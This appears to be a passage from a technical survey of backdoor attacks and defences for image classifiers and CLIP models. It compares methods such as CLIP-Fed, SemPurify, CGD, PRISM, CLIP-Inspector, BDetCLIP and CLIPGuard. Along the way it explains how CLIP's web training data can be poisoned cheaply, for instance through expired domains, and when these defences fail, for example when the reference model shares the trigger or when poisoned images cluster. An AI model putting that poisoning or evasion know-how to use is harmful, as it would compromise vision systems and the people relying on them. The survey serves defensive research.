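Gai and colleagues simulated 100 clients with different mixes of classes in their data. They tested four attacks: BadNets, a version of BadNets that divides the trigger among several clients, and two that tamper with the most sensitive layers. The table lists clean accuracy, then ASR, each averaged over the four attacks. FLAME combines clustering with added noise, and FEDCPA compares the models' most important parameters. CIFAR-10-LT is a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

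| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | FEDCPA | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5% / 55.0% | 72.3% / 3.6% | 77.7% / 19.8% | 80.2% / 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 71.4% / 43.4% | 68.6% / 5.4% | 72.0% / 3.8% | 72.5% / 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.3% / 53.7% | 44.2% / 10.3% | 48.3% / 0.9% | 45.3% / 0.3% |

CLIP-Fed had the lowest average ASR on every dataset, although FEDCPA was more accurate on CIFAR-100. Average ASR was already low without a defence because the two layer attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

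It is unclear how much CLIP contributes. On CIFAR-10, removing the feature correction raised the ASR for BadNets from 2.6% to 6.3%, and removing the second part instead raised it to 7.4%. Gai and colleagues didn't test the filter with both parts removed, and FLAME, which doesn't use CLIP, achieved 3.6% on the same attack. The better evidence is from CIFAR-10-LT. When the share of malicious clients rose from 20% to 40%, FEDCPA's ASR against BadNets rose from 5.5% to 96.5% and FLAME's from 5.2% to 10.6%, while CLIP-Fed's rose only from 4.5% to 4.9%. This suggests that the retraining removes backdoors that get past a filter.

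However, the noise is based on a block of pixels, and the tests do not include a warp such as WaNet. The rival defences also all date from 2023 or earlier. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports an ASR below 1% on CIFAR-100 for a newer method, FedDAB, so CLIP-Fed's lead over older methods may be weak evidence of how it compares with current ones.

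### Rebuilding the image and leaving the classifier alone

A company that uses someone else's classifier may be unable to retrain it. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) instead blurs each incoming image to destroy any trigger, then uses an image generator to restore the lost detail.

A generator may restore the wrong detail, so SemPurify passes the image through the Recognize Anything Model (RAM) before blurring it. RAM produces an embedding and a list of tags. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then rebuilds the picture from the blurred version, the tags and the embedding. SemPurify processes every image this way and flags none. In one example, a photo of a church carried a patch that made the classifier label it "dog". The patch caused RAM to add the tags "daylight" and "lead to", but nothing about dogs. The defender has to trust RAM, much as PRISM's user has to trust CLIP.

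Yu and colleagues tested five attacks, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet. The table gives average clean accuracy, then ASR, then the share of triggered images assigned their true class. ZIP also blurs and rebuilds images, but without the semantic guidance. DataElixir first tries to detect triggered images and rebuilds only those. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | No defence | ZIP | DataElixir | SemPurify |
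|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4 / 99.9 / 10.1% | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7% | 88.6 / 1.3 / 68.9% | 86.3 / 1.2 / 85.0% |
| GTSRB | 98.1 / 99.8 / 5.9% | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3% | 94.8 / 13.6 / 34.3% | 90.8 / 2.4 / 85.8% |
| Imagenette | 86.2 / 89.9 / 18.8% | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8% | 86.3 / 34.4 / 55.7% | 83.7 / 3.2 / 82.6% |

SemPurify was the best at recovering the true class. It skips detection and alters every image, so no triggered image reaches the classifier unchanged, but it also does some damage to every clean image. On traffic signs, this damage lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. DataElixir leaves most clean images untouched and so keeps a higher clean accuracy, but any triggered image it fails to detect passes to the classifier as is.

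Most of the benefit comes from the embedding. With tags alone, the ASR on Imagenette was below 0.4% for the four attacks other than PhysicalBA, which uses a sturdier patch. But only 60% to 71% of triggered images were classified correctly, because a list of words leaves out too much of the picture. Adding the tags to the embedding helped most when the trigger was a faint cartoon, raising this share from 72.6% to 77.7%. For WaNet, it lowered the share from 82.7% to 76.9%.

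SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per image on an A100, about 40 times as long as PRISM on the same type of processor.

### Successful repair is weak evidence of good detection

The CGD ablation most clearly separates the effect of sorting the images from the effect of training on them. Its variants differ in how they train on the sorted images, and their ASR ranges from 93.8% to 0.1%. A low ASR therefore can't be credited to the sorting alone, and the sorting may have worked even when the ASR is high. The guarantee in the CGD appendix covers only the sorting, not the classifier after retraining.

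Repair can also succeed with a much worse detector. Xu and colleagues added random noise to CLIP's scores until its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only 7.5%. CGD still reduced the ASR to 0.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. Random guessing among 200 classes would be 0.5% accurate, so the noisy scores still carried some information, and the noise didn't affect the classifier's own score. But a defender who used this version of CLIP to accuse a data supplier would have very little evidence.

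The reverse problem appears with I-BAU and GCB, where a subset good enough for CGD's own retraining seems to have been too contaminated for another method. Measuring how clean the subset is requires counting its poisoned images, which researchers can do in an experiment but a defender can't, because the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned.

The same defender can't measure the ASR either, because that requires the trigger. After running CGD, their classifier is probably safer, but they still can't tell clearly whether it ever had a backdoor. To investigate, they could keep the original classifier and collect the images that it and the repaired one classify differently. If the original had assigned most of those images to a single class, the defender could suspect that class of being the backdoor's target. Retraining also changes some ordinary predictions, so they would first need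 to know how many such changes to expect when retraining a clean classifier.

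## What if the reference model is itself backdoored?

CGD and PRISM both rely on CLIP to contradict a label that a trigger produced. CLIP can do this only if it hasn't learned the same link between the trigger and the target class, and most published tests assume that it hasn't. But CLIP can be backdoored too. The consequences depend on how closely its backdoor matches the classifier's and on what other evidence the defence uses.

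### How an attacker can poison CLIP

CLIP learns from images and captions collected from the web, and nobody checks them all by hand. An attacker can put a trigger on some images and pair them with captions that name the target class, such as "a photo of an airplane". The contrastive loss pulls each image's embedding towards its caption's embedding. Since the poisoned images have little else in common, the image encoder learns to associate the trigger with airplanes.

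Such an attack needs very little poisoned data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training data gave an almost perfect attack success rate. Attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10%. A rate of 0.01% would be about 300 images in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and 40,000 of the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used.

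An attacker can poison the training data without breaking into anything, because curators typically keep only a list of links to the images, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls what its links lead to. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which $10 worth of expiring domains was enough to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset.

A backdoor can also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues found one in the unmodified CC3M dataset, and a popular model released by OpenCLIP, a project that trains open versions of CLIP, had learned it. CGD and PRISM also use an OpenCLIP model, trained on the web collection LAION-2B. A defender therefore shouldn't assume that a public model is clean just because many people use it.

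### When both models have a backdoor

Both defences have been tested with a deliberately backdoored CLIP. The suspect classifier had a BadNets backdoor each time, and the tests varied how CLIP's backdoor related to it. The PRISM tests used CIFAR-10, and the clean accuracy (CA) in the CGD tests suggests that those did too.

| CLIP's backdoor | CGD: CA | CGD: ASR | PRISM: CA | PRISM: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
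| None | 92.8% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| Different trigger | 92.8% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different target | 92.3% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, same target | 92.3% | 0.1% | 93.7% | 100% |

The two defences use different evidence, which explains the apparent contradiction in the last row. PRISM accepts the classifier's prediction if CLIP's scores support it enough. When the trigger makes both models favour "airplane", that support is strong, so PRISM accepts the wrong answer every time.

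CGD also uses the suspect classifier's own loss early in training, which doesn't depend on CLIP. If CLIP has the same backdoor, it assigns a high probability to "airplane" for a dog image containing the trigger, so the label seems to fit, as it does in a clean-label attack. In both cases, CGD finds the poisoned images because the classifier learns the trigger unusually quickly. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that the BadNets trigger is a simple, fixed pattern.

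CGD's resistance to a compromised CLIP may therefore not extend to triggers that are harder to learn. Sorting by the classifier's score alone worked poorly against dynamic and clean-image attacks even when CLIP was clean. Tests by Xu and colleagues on SVHN's house numbers also suggest this limit. CLIP does little better than guessing on SVHN, so CGD depended almost entirely on the classifier's score. CGD reduced the ASR to 0.1% for Blend and 8.6% for CTRL, but left it at 100% for BPP, a dynamic attack. CLIP was only inaccurate in that test, and a CLIP backdoored to favor the attacker's label would be no more helpful.

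CGD also trains the classifier to imitate CLIP, which could copy CLIP's backdoor into the classifier. Xu and colleagues measured this separately and found that, after CGD, the classifier assigned at most 0.6% of images with CLIP's trigger to CLIP's target class. This is unsurprising when the two triggers differ, because the training data doesn't contain CLIP's trigger. It is harder to explain when the trigger is the same but the targets differ, because CGD then trains the classifier to give CLIP's wrong answer on triggered images. The BadNets trigger is easy to find, which explains why the old backdoor disappears but not why a new one doesn't form. A new one may not form because CGD gives CLIP's guidance very little weight.

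PRISM's good results in the middle rows need a similar check, which the published figures don't include. Suppose the same trigger makes the classifier output "airplane" and CLIP output "ship". PRISM rejects "airplane" because CLIP doesn't support it, so Xu and colleagues argue that CLIP's backdoor helps the defence. But PRISM replaces a rejected prediction with CLIP's top class, so it would probably label a dog image with the trigger "ship". The ASR is 0.0% because it counts only "airplane" outputs.

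PRISM could even add a backdoor to a clean classifier. If only CLIP responds to a trigger, the classifier correctly predicts "dog" while CLIP strongly favours "ship". PRISM may then discard the right answer and output the wrong one. A defender worried that CLIP is backdoored could leave rejected images unlabelled, but would then get no answer for the clean images that PRISM rejects.

### How likely is a shared backdoor?

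Xu and colleagues argue that the worst case requires an attacker to compromise two separate supply chains, one for the classifier and one for a widely used public model. This argument is reasonable if a company trained its classifier on private photos, but less convincing if both models were trained on public images, because one set of poisoned web pages could reach both training sets. The same supplier might also provide both the classifier and a specialised reference model.

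An attacker may not need to tamper with CLIP. CLIP responds to words printed in a picture, so the written name of the target class can influence it much as a planted trigger would. To test this, Xu and colleagues put the word "Plane" in the bottom-left corner of CIFAR-10 images, in red letters about a fifth of the image's height. Clean CLIP classified 60.1% of these images as airplanes, compared with 0.2% of images with the original trigger.

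PRISM's attack success rate rose from 1.3% to 15.6%, which is bad but much lower than the rate for CLIP alone. Xu and colleagues credit the visual prototypes, which average the images that PRISM has accepted for each class. A frog with "Plane" written beside it may match the phrase "a photo of an airplane", but it doesn't look much like the average airplane. The prototypes offer less protection against a backdoor in CLIP's image encoder, because that encoder produces both the prototypes and the embedding of the new image.

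### A specialist that can't be trusted

The risk of a shared backdoor is greatest in specialised fields, where general CLIP performs poorly and fewer people have examined the specialist models. Xu and colleagues studied this problem on LC25000, a five-class set of microscope images of lung and colon tissue. The suspect classifier was a ResNet, and the specialist reference was QuiltNet, a vision-language model for pathology. They planted the same backdoor in both and assumed that only general CLIP was clean.

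| Set-up | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without a defence | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| CLIP alone | 53.7% | 0.6% |
| QuiltNet alone | 75.2% | 98.1% |
| CLIP checks the classifier | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| QuiltNet checks the classifier | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| CLIP checks QuiltNet | 79.2% | 3.2% |
| CLIP checks QuiltNet, which checks the classifier | 95.8% | 4.5% |

QuiltNet offered no protection, and the defender could not have known this from its accuracy on clean images, where it looked like a much better reference than CLIP. Checking the classifier with CLIP stopped the attack but raised the error rate on clean images from 1.3% to 12.1%, which is hard to accept in a diagnostic tool.

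PRISM addresses this risk with what Xu and colleagues call a trust chain. It first treats QuiltNet, the specialist model, as the suspect classifier and CLIP as the reference, and overrides QuiltNet's answer when CLIP gives it too little support. The screened QuiltNet then becomes the reference for the classifier being tested.

Suppose a trigger makes both QuiltNet and the classifier label a tumour "benign". CLIP may not recognise the tumour, but it has never learned to associate the trigger with "benign". If CLIP's support for that label is low enough, PRISM discards QuiltNet's answer. The classifier's prediction then lacks QuiltNet's support, so PRISM rejects it too. On ordinary images, PRISM keeps most of QuiltNet's answers, so the final check makes fewer mistakes than CLIP would.

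The chain's error rate on clean images was 4.2%, about a third of the rate with CLIP alone, but its ASR was one percentage point higher. The chain still made about three times as many mistakes on clean images as the undefended classifier, and every image had to pass through three models.

CLIP's success in the first step depended partly on the target class. CLIP misclassified 46.3% of clean images, so each of the four wrong classes would receive about 12% if the errors were spread evenly. But it assigned only 0.6% of triggered images to the target, which suggests that it rarely chooses that class by mistake. If an attacker picked a class that CLIP often confuses with others, CLIP would agree with more of the wrong answers. The published study covers one dataset and one shared trigger.

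With the chain, the defender still has to trust a model, which is now CLIP. If CLIP had the same trigger and target as the other two models, all three would agree, and the defence would fail as it did on CIFAR-10. A defender therefore has good reason to examine CLIP before using it.

### Looking for poison in CLIP's training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. Many detectors designed for classifiers need class labels, which captions don't provide. Huang and colleagues found that older, general-purpose methods for finding outliers worked better, because poisoned images have far fewer close neighbours in CLIP's embedding space than clean images.

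Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an image's embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. This distance is large if the neighbourhood is sparse. One of the methods they used, the simplified local outlier factor, compares it with the same distance for each of the $k$ neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A typical image scores about 1 because its surroundings are roughly as dense as its neighbours'. If $d_k(q)$ is 0.6 and the neighbours' distances are all 0.3, the score is 2. The comparison is local, so an unusual but genuine subject doesn't score highly merely because few photos show it, since its neighbours are usually just as isolated.

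A second method, dimensionality-aware outlier detection, raises each ratio to a power:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}.$$

The exponent, called the local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly the number of points grows as the radius around $o$ increases. Doubling the radius takes in about four times as many points in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. A small difference in distance can therefore mean a large difference in density. For example, a distance ratio of 1.2 becomes a density ratio of 1.44 in two dimensions and about 6.2 in ten.

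These calculations are fast enough for large datasets; Huang and colleagues report that cleaning CC3M takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Judging by the formulas, the method would fail if so many poisoned images clustered together that an image's $k$ nearest neighbours were all poisoned too, because the ratios would then return to about 1. The method therefore suits CLIP well, since attacks on CLIP need so little poisoned data, but an attacker who could add much more might escape detection.

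A defender who finds poison still has to retrain CLIP or choose another version. Someone who has only downloaded the weights usually can't retrain it and may not know exactly what data it was trained on.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A defender who has the model's weights but no training data can search for a small change to images that makes the model output one particular class. Jindal and colleagues developed CLIP-Inspector to do this for prompt-tuned models. They assume the attacker is a company that tunes the prompts for a customer and plants a backdoor in the small network that adjusts them. The attack leaves both encoders unchanged, so methods that check for a damaged encoder do not detect it.

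For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on as many images as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

Here $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and class $c$. The limit lets each pixel change by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps, which is too small to see. The set $D$ contains 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes. The defender doesn't need images from the task, because these backdoors also work on unrelated images.

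After 32 optimisation steps, CLIP-Inspector computes each class's success rate (the share of held-out images that the perturbation sends to that class) and its average loss during the search. A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector standardises both across the classes, subtracts the loss from the success rate, and standardises the result again. If one class's score stands out enough, it flags the model as backdoored, with that class as the target.

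Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models across ten datasets, with backdoors from four attacks (BadCLIP, Blend, WaNet and SIBA). It classified 47 of the models correctly, and its AUROC was 0.973. Two older methods also reconstruct triggers, but are designed for triggers that change only a few pixels. Their AUROCs were 0.495 and 0.687, where 0.5 is chance.

The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every model backdoored would be right 80% of the time if ten datasets each had four backdoored models, one per attack, and one clean model. AUROC is the better measure, but ten clean models would be too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

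By default, CLIP-Inspector flags a model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, it would flag about two-thirds of clean 50-class models by chance. Jindal and colleagues sensibly suggest using a few models known to be clean or backdoored to set the threshold, when such models are available.

The method can also help repair a model. When Jindal and colleagues trained backdoored models on images that carried the reconstructed perturbation and the correct labels, the ASR fell below 10% and clean accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. They also report that CLIP-Inspector, unmodified, detected backdoors in CLIP's encoders. This result is more relevant to CGD and PRISM, which use CLIP without the prompt-adjusting network. A defender could test for the backdoors that would do the most harm by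 listing the task's class names as candidates.

### Checking images when only CLIP's outputs are available

Some users can reach CLIP only through a service that returns embeddings. They can't search the weights for a backdoor, but they can check each image for signs that it has activated one.

BDetCLIP, the method of Niu and colleagues, compares an image with two kinds of text. For every class, GPT-4 writes several sentences about the class's appearance and behaviour, such as the shape and colour of a goldfish. It also writes a sentence of at most ten words on an unrelated subject, which BDetCLIP attaches to the class name. One example describes "a photo of a goldfish" and then a busy city street. The image's score is

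$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{j}\Big[\cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(x),\, \bar{t}_j\big) - \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(x),\, r_j\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar{t}_j$ is the average embedding of the relevant sentences for class $j$ and $r_j$ is the embedding of the version with the unrelated sentence. The sum covers all classes because the defender doesn't know which one the image belongs to.

A clean image generally matches the relevant descriptions better, so its score is relatively high. A trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that CLIP has learned to associate with a class name, but not with scales, fins or city streets. The words around the name therefore have less effect on how well a triggered image matches the text, so BDetCLIP flags images with low scores. For example, if the average difference over 1,000 classes is 0.06 for a clean image and 0.01 for a triggered one, their scores are 60 and 10. This reasoning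 would apply less well to a trigger with a rich meaning.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, look for the region of the image that contains the trigger. Their method, CLIPGuard, divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. If a small patch controls the embedding, masking that patch should move the embedding a lot.

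Masking a dog's face could also change the embedding a lot, so the first step only provides candidates. CLIPGuard uses a segmentation model to outline regions within the sensitive cells, fills in each region with plausible background, and compares the result with the original. Its score combines the change in the embedding with the drop in similarity to the texts that best matched the original. If the score is high, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repaired image.

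Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard on Imagenette and STL-10, a set of images of everyday objects. They fine-tuned CLIP on data in which 10% of the images carried a trigger. The seven kinds of trigger included patches, blended patterns and printed words. The lowest attack success rate was 1.05% and the highest clean accuracy was 86.34%. A trigger spread evenly over the image should be harder to locate than a patch, since no single region contains it.

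Both methods check images one at a time and don't certify that a CLIP model is clean, so the defender has to keep running them for as long as CLIP is in use. In principle, they could screen the images that PRISM receives and catch triggers that affect both the classifier and CLIP. But their tests cover a simpler problem, in which CLIP's embeddings are used directly to classify the images.

### A backdoor can be active in one use and hidden in another

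Whatever method a defender chooses, the test has to resemble how they will use CLIP. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced five published backdoors in CLIP and tried each model in several applications. Three of the backdoors (BadEncoder, contrastive poisoning and one of two attacks named BadCLIP) succeeded almost every time when an application classified pictures or reused CLIP's image features. The same three had a success rate of 0.0001 in image-text retrieval, which ranks candidates by how well an image and a text match, so a defender who tested only retrieval would have thought the models were harmless.

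To find out which part of CLIP carried the backdoor, Xiang and colleagues swapped encoders between clean and backdoored models. For BadEncoder, a backdoored image encoder paired with a clean text encoder gave an attack success rate of 0.9998. A clean image encoder paired with a backdoored text encoder gave 0.0988, about chance for CIFAR-10's ten classes. The other two models showed the same pattern. CGD and PRISM classify images with CLIP, and alignment maps use its image embeddings, so a backdoor in the image encoder threatens all three.

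The other BadCLIP attack, which Jindal and colleagues also studied, works through prompt tuning. It always succeeded when both the trigger and the tampered prompt were present, and succeeded in about 10% of cases when either was missing. This suggests a defender could avoid the attack by writing fixed class descriptions instead of using the supplied prompts. However, Xiang and colleagues also report that the attack worked fully when an application reused the image features. That result is hard to reconcile with an attack that leaves the encoders untouched.

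The fifth attack, ToxicTextCLIP, poisons captions instead of images and had little effect in any of the applications tested. Xiang and colleagues therefore built a stronger text-based backdoor, BadTextTower, which makes CLIP treat any query containing a trigger as a request for the attacker's target. It redirected 99.1% of triggered queries but succeeded only 0.17% of the time in applications that used images alone. BadTextTower would seriously affect a search engine, where the public types the queries. CGD and PRISM are less exposed, because the defender writes the class names and the attacker can normally change only the images.
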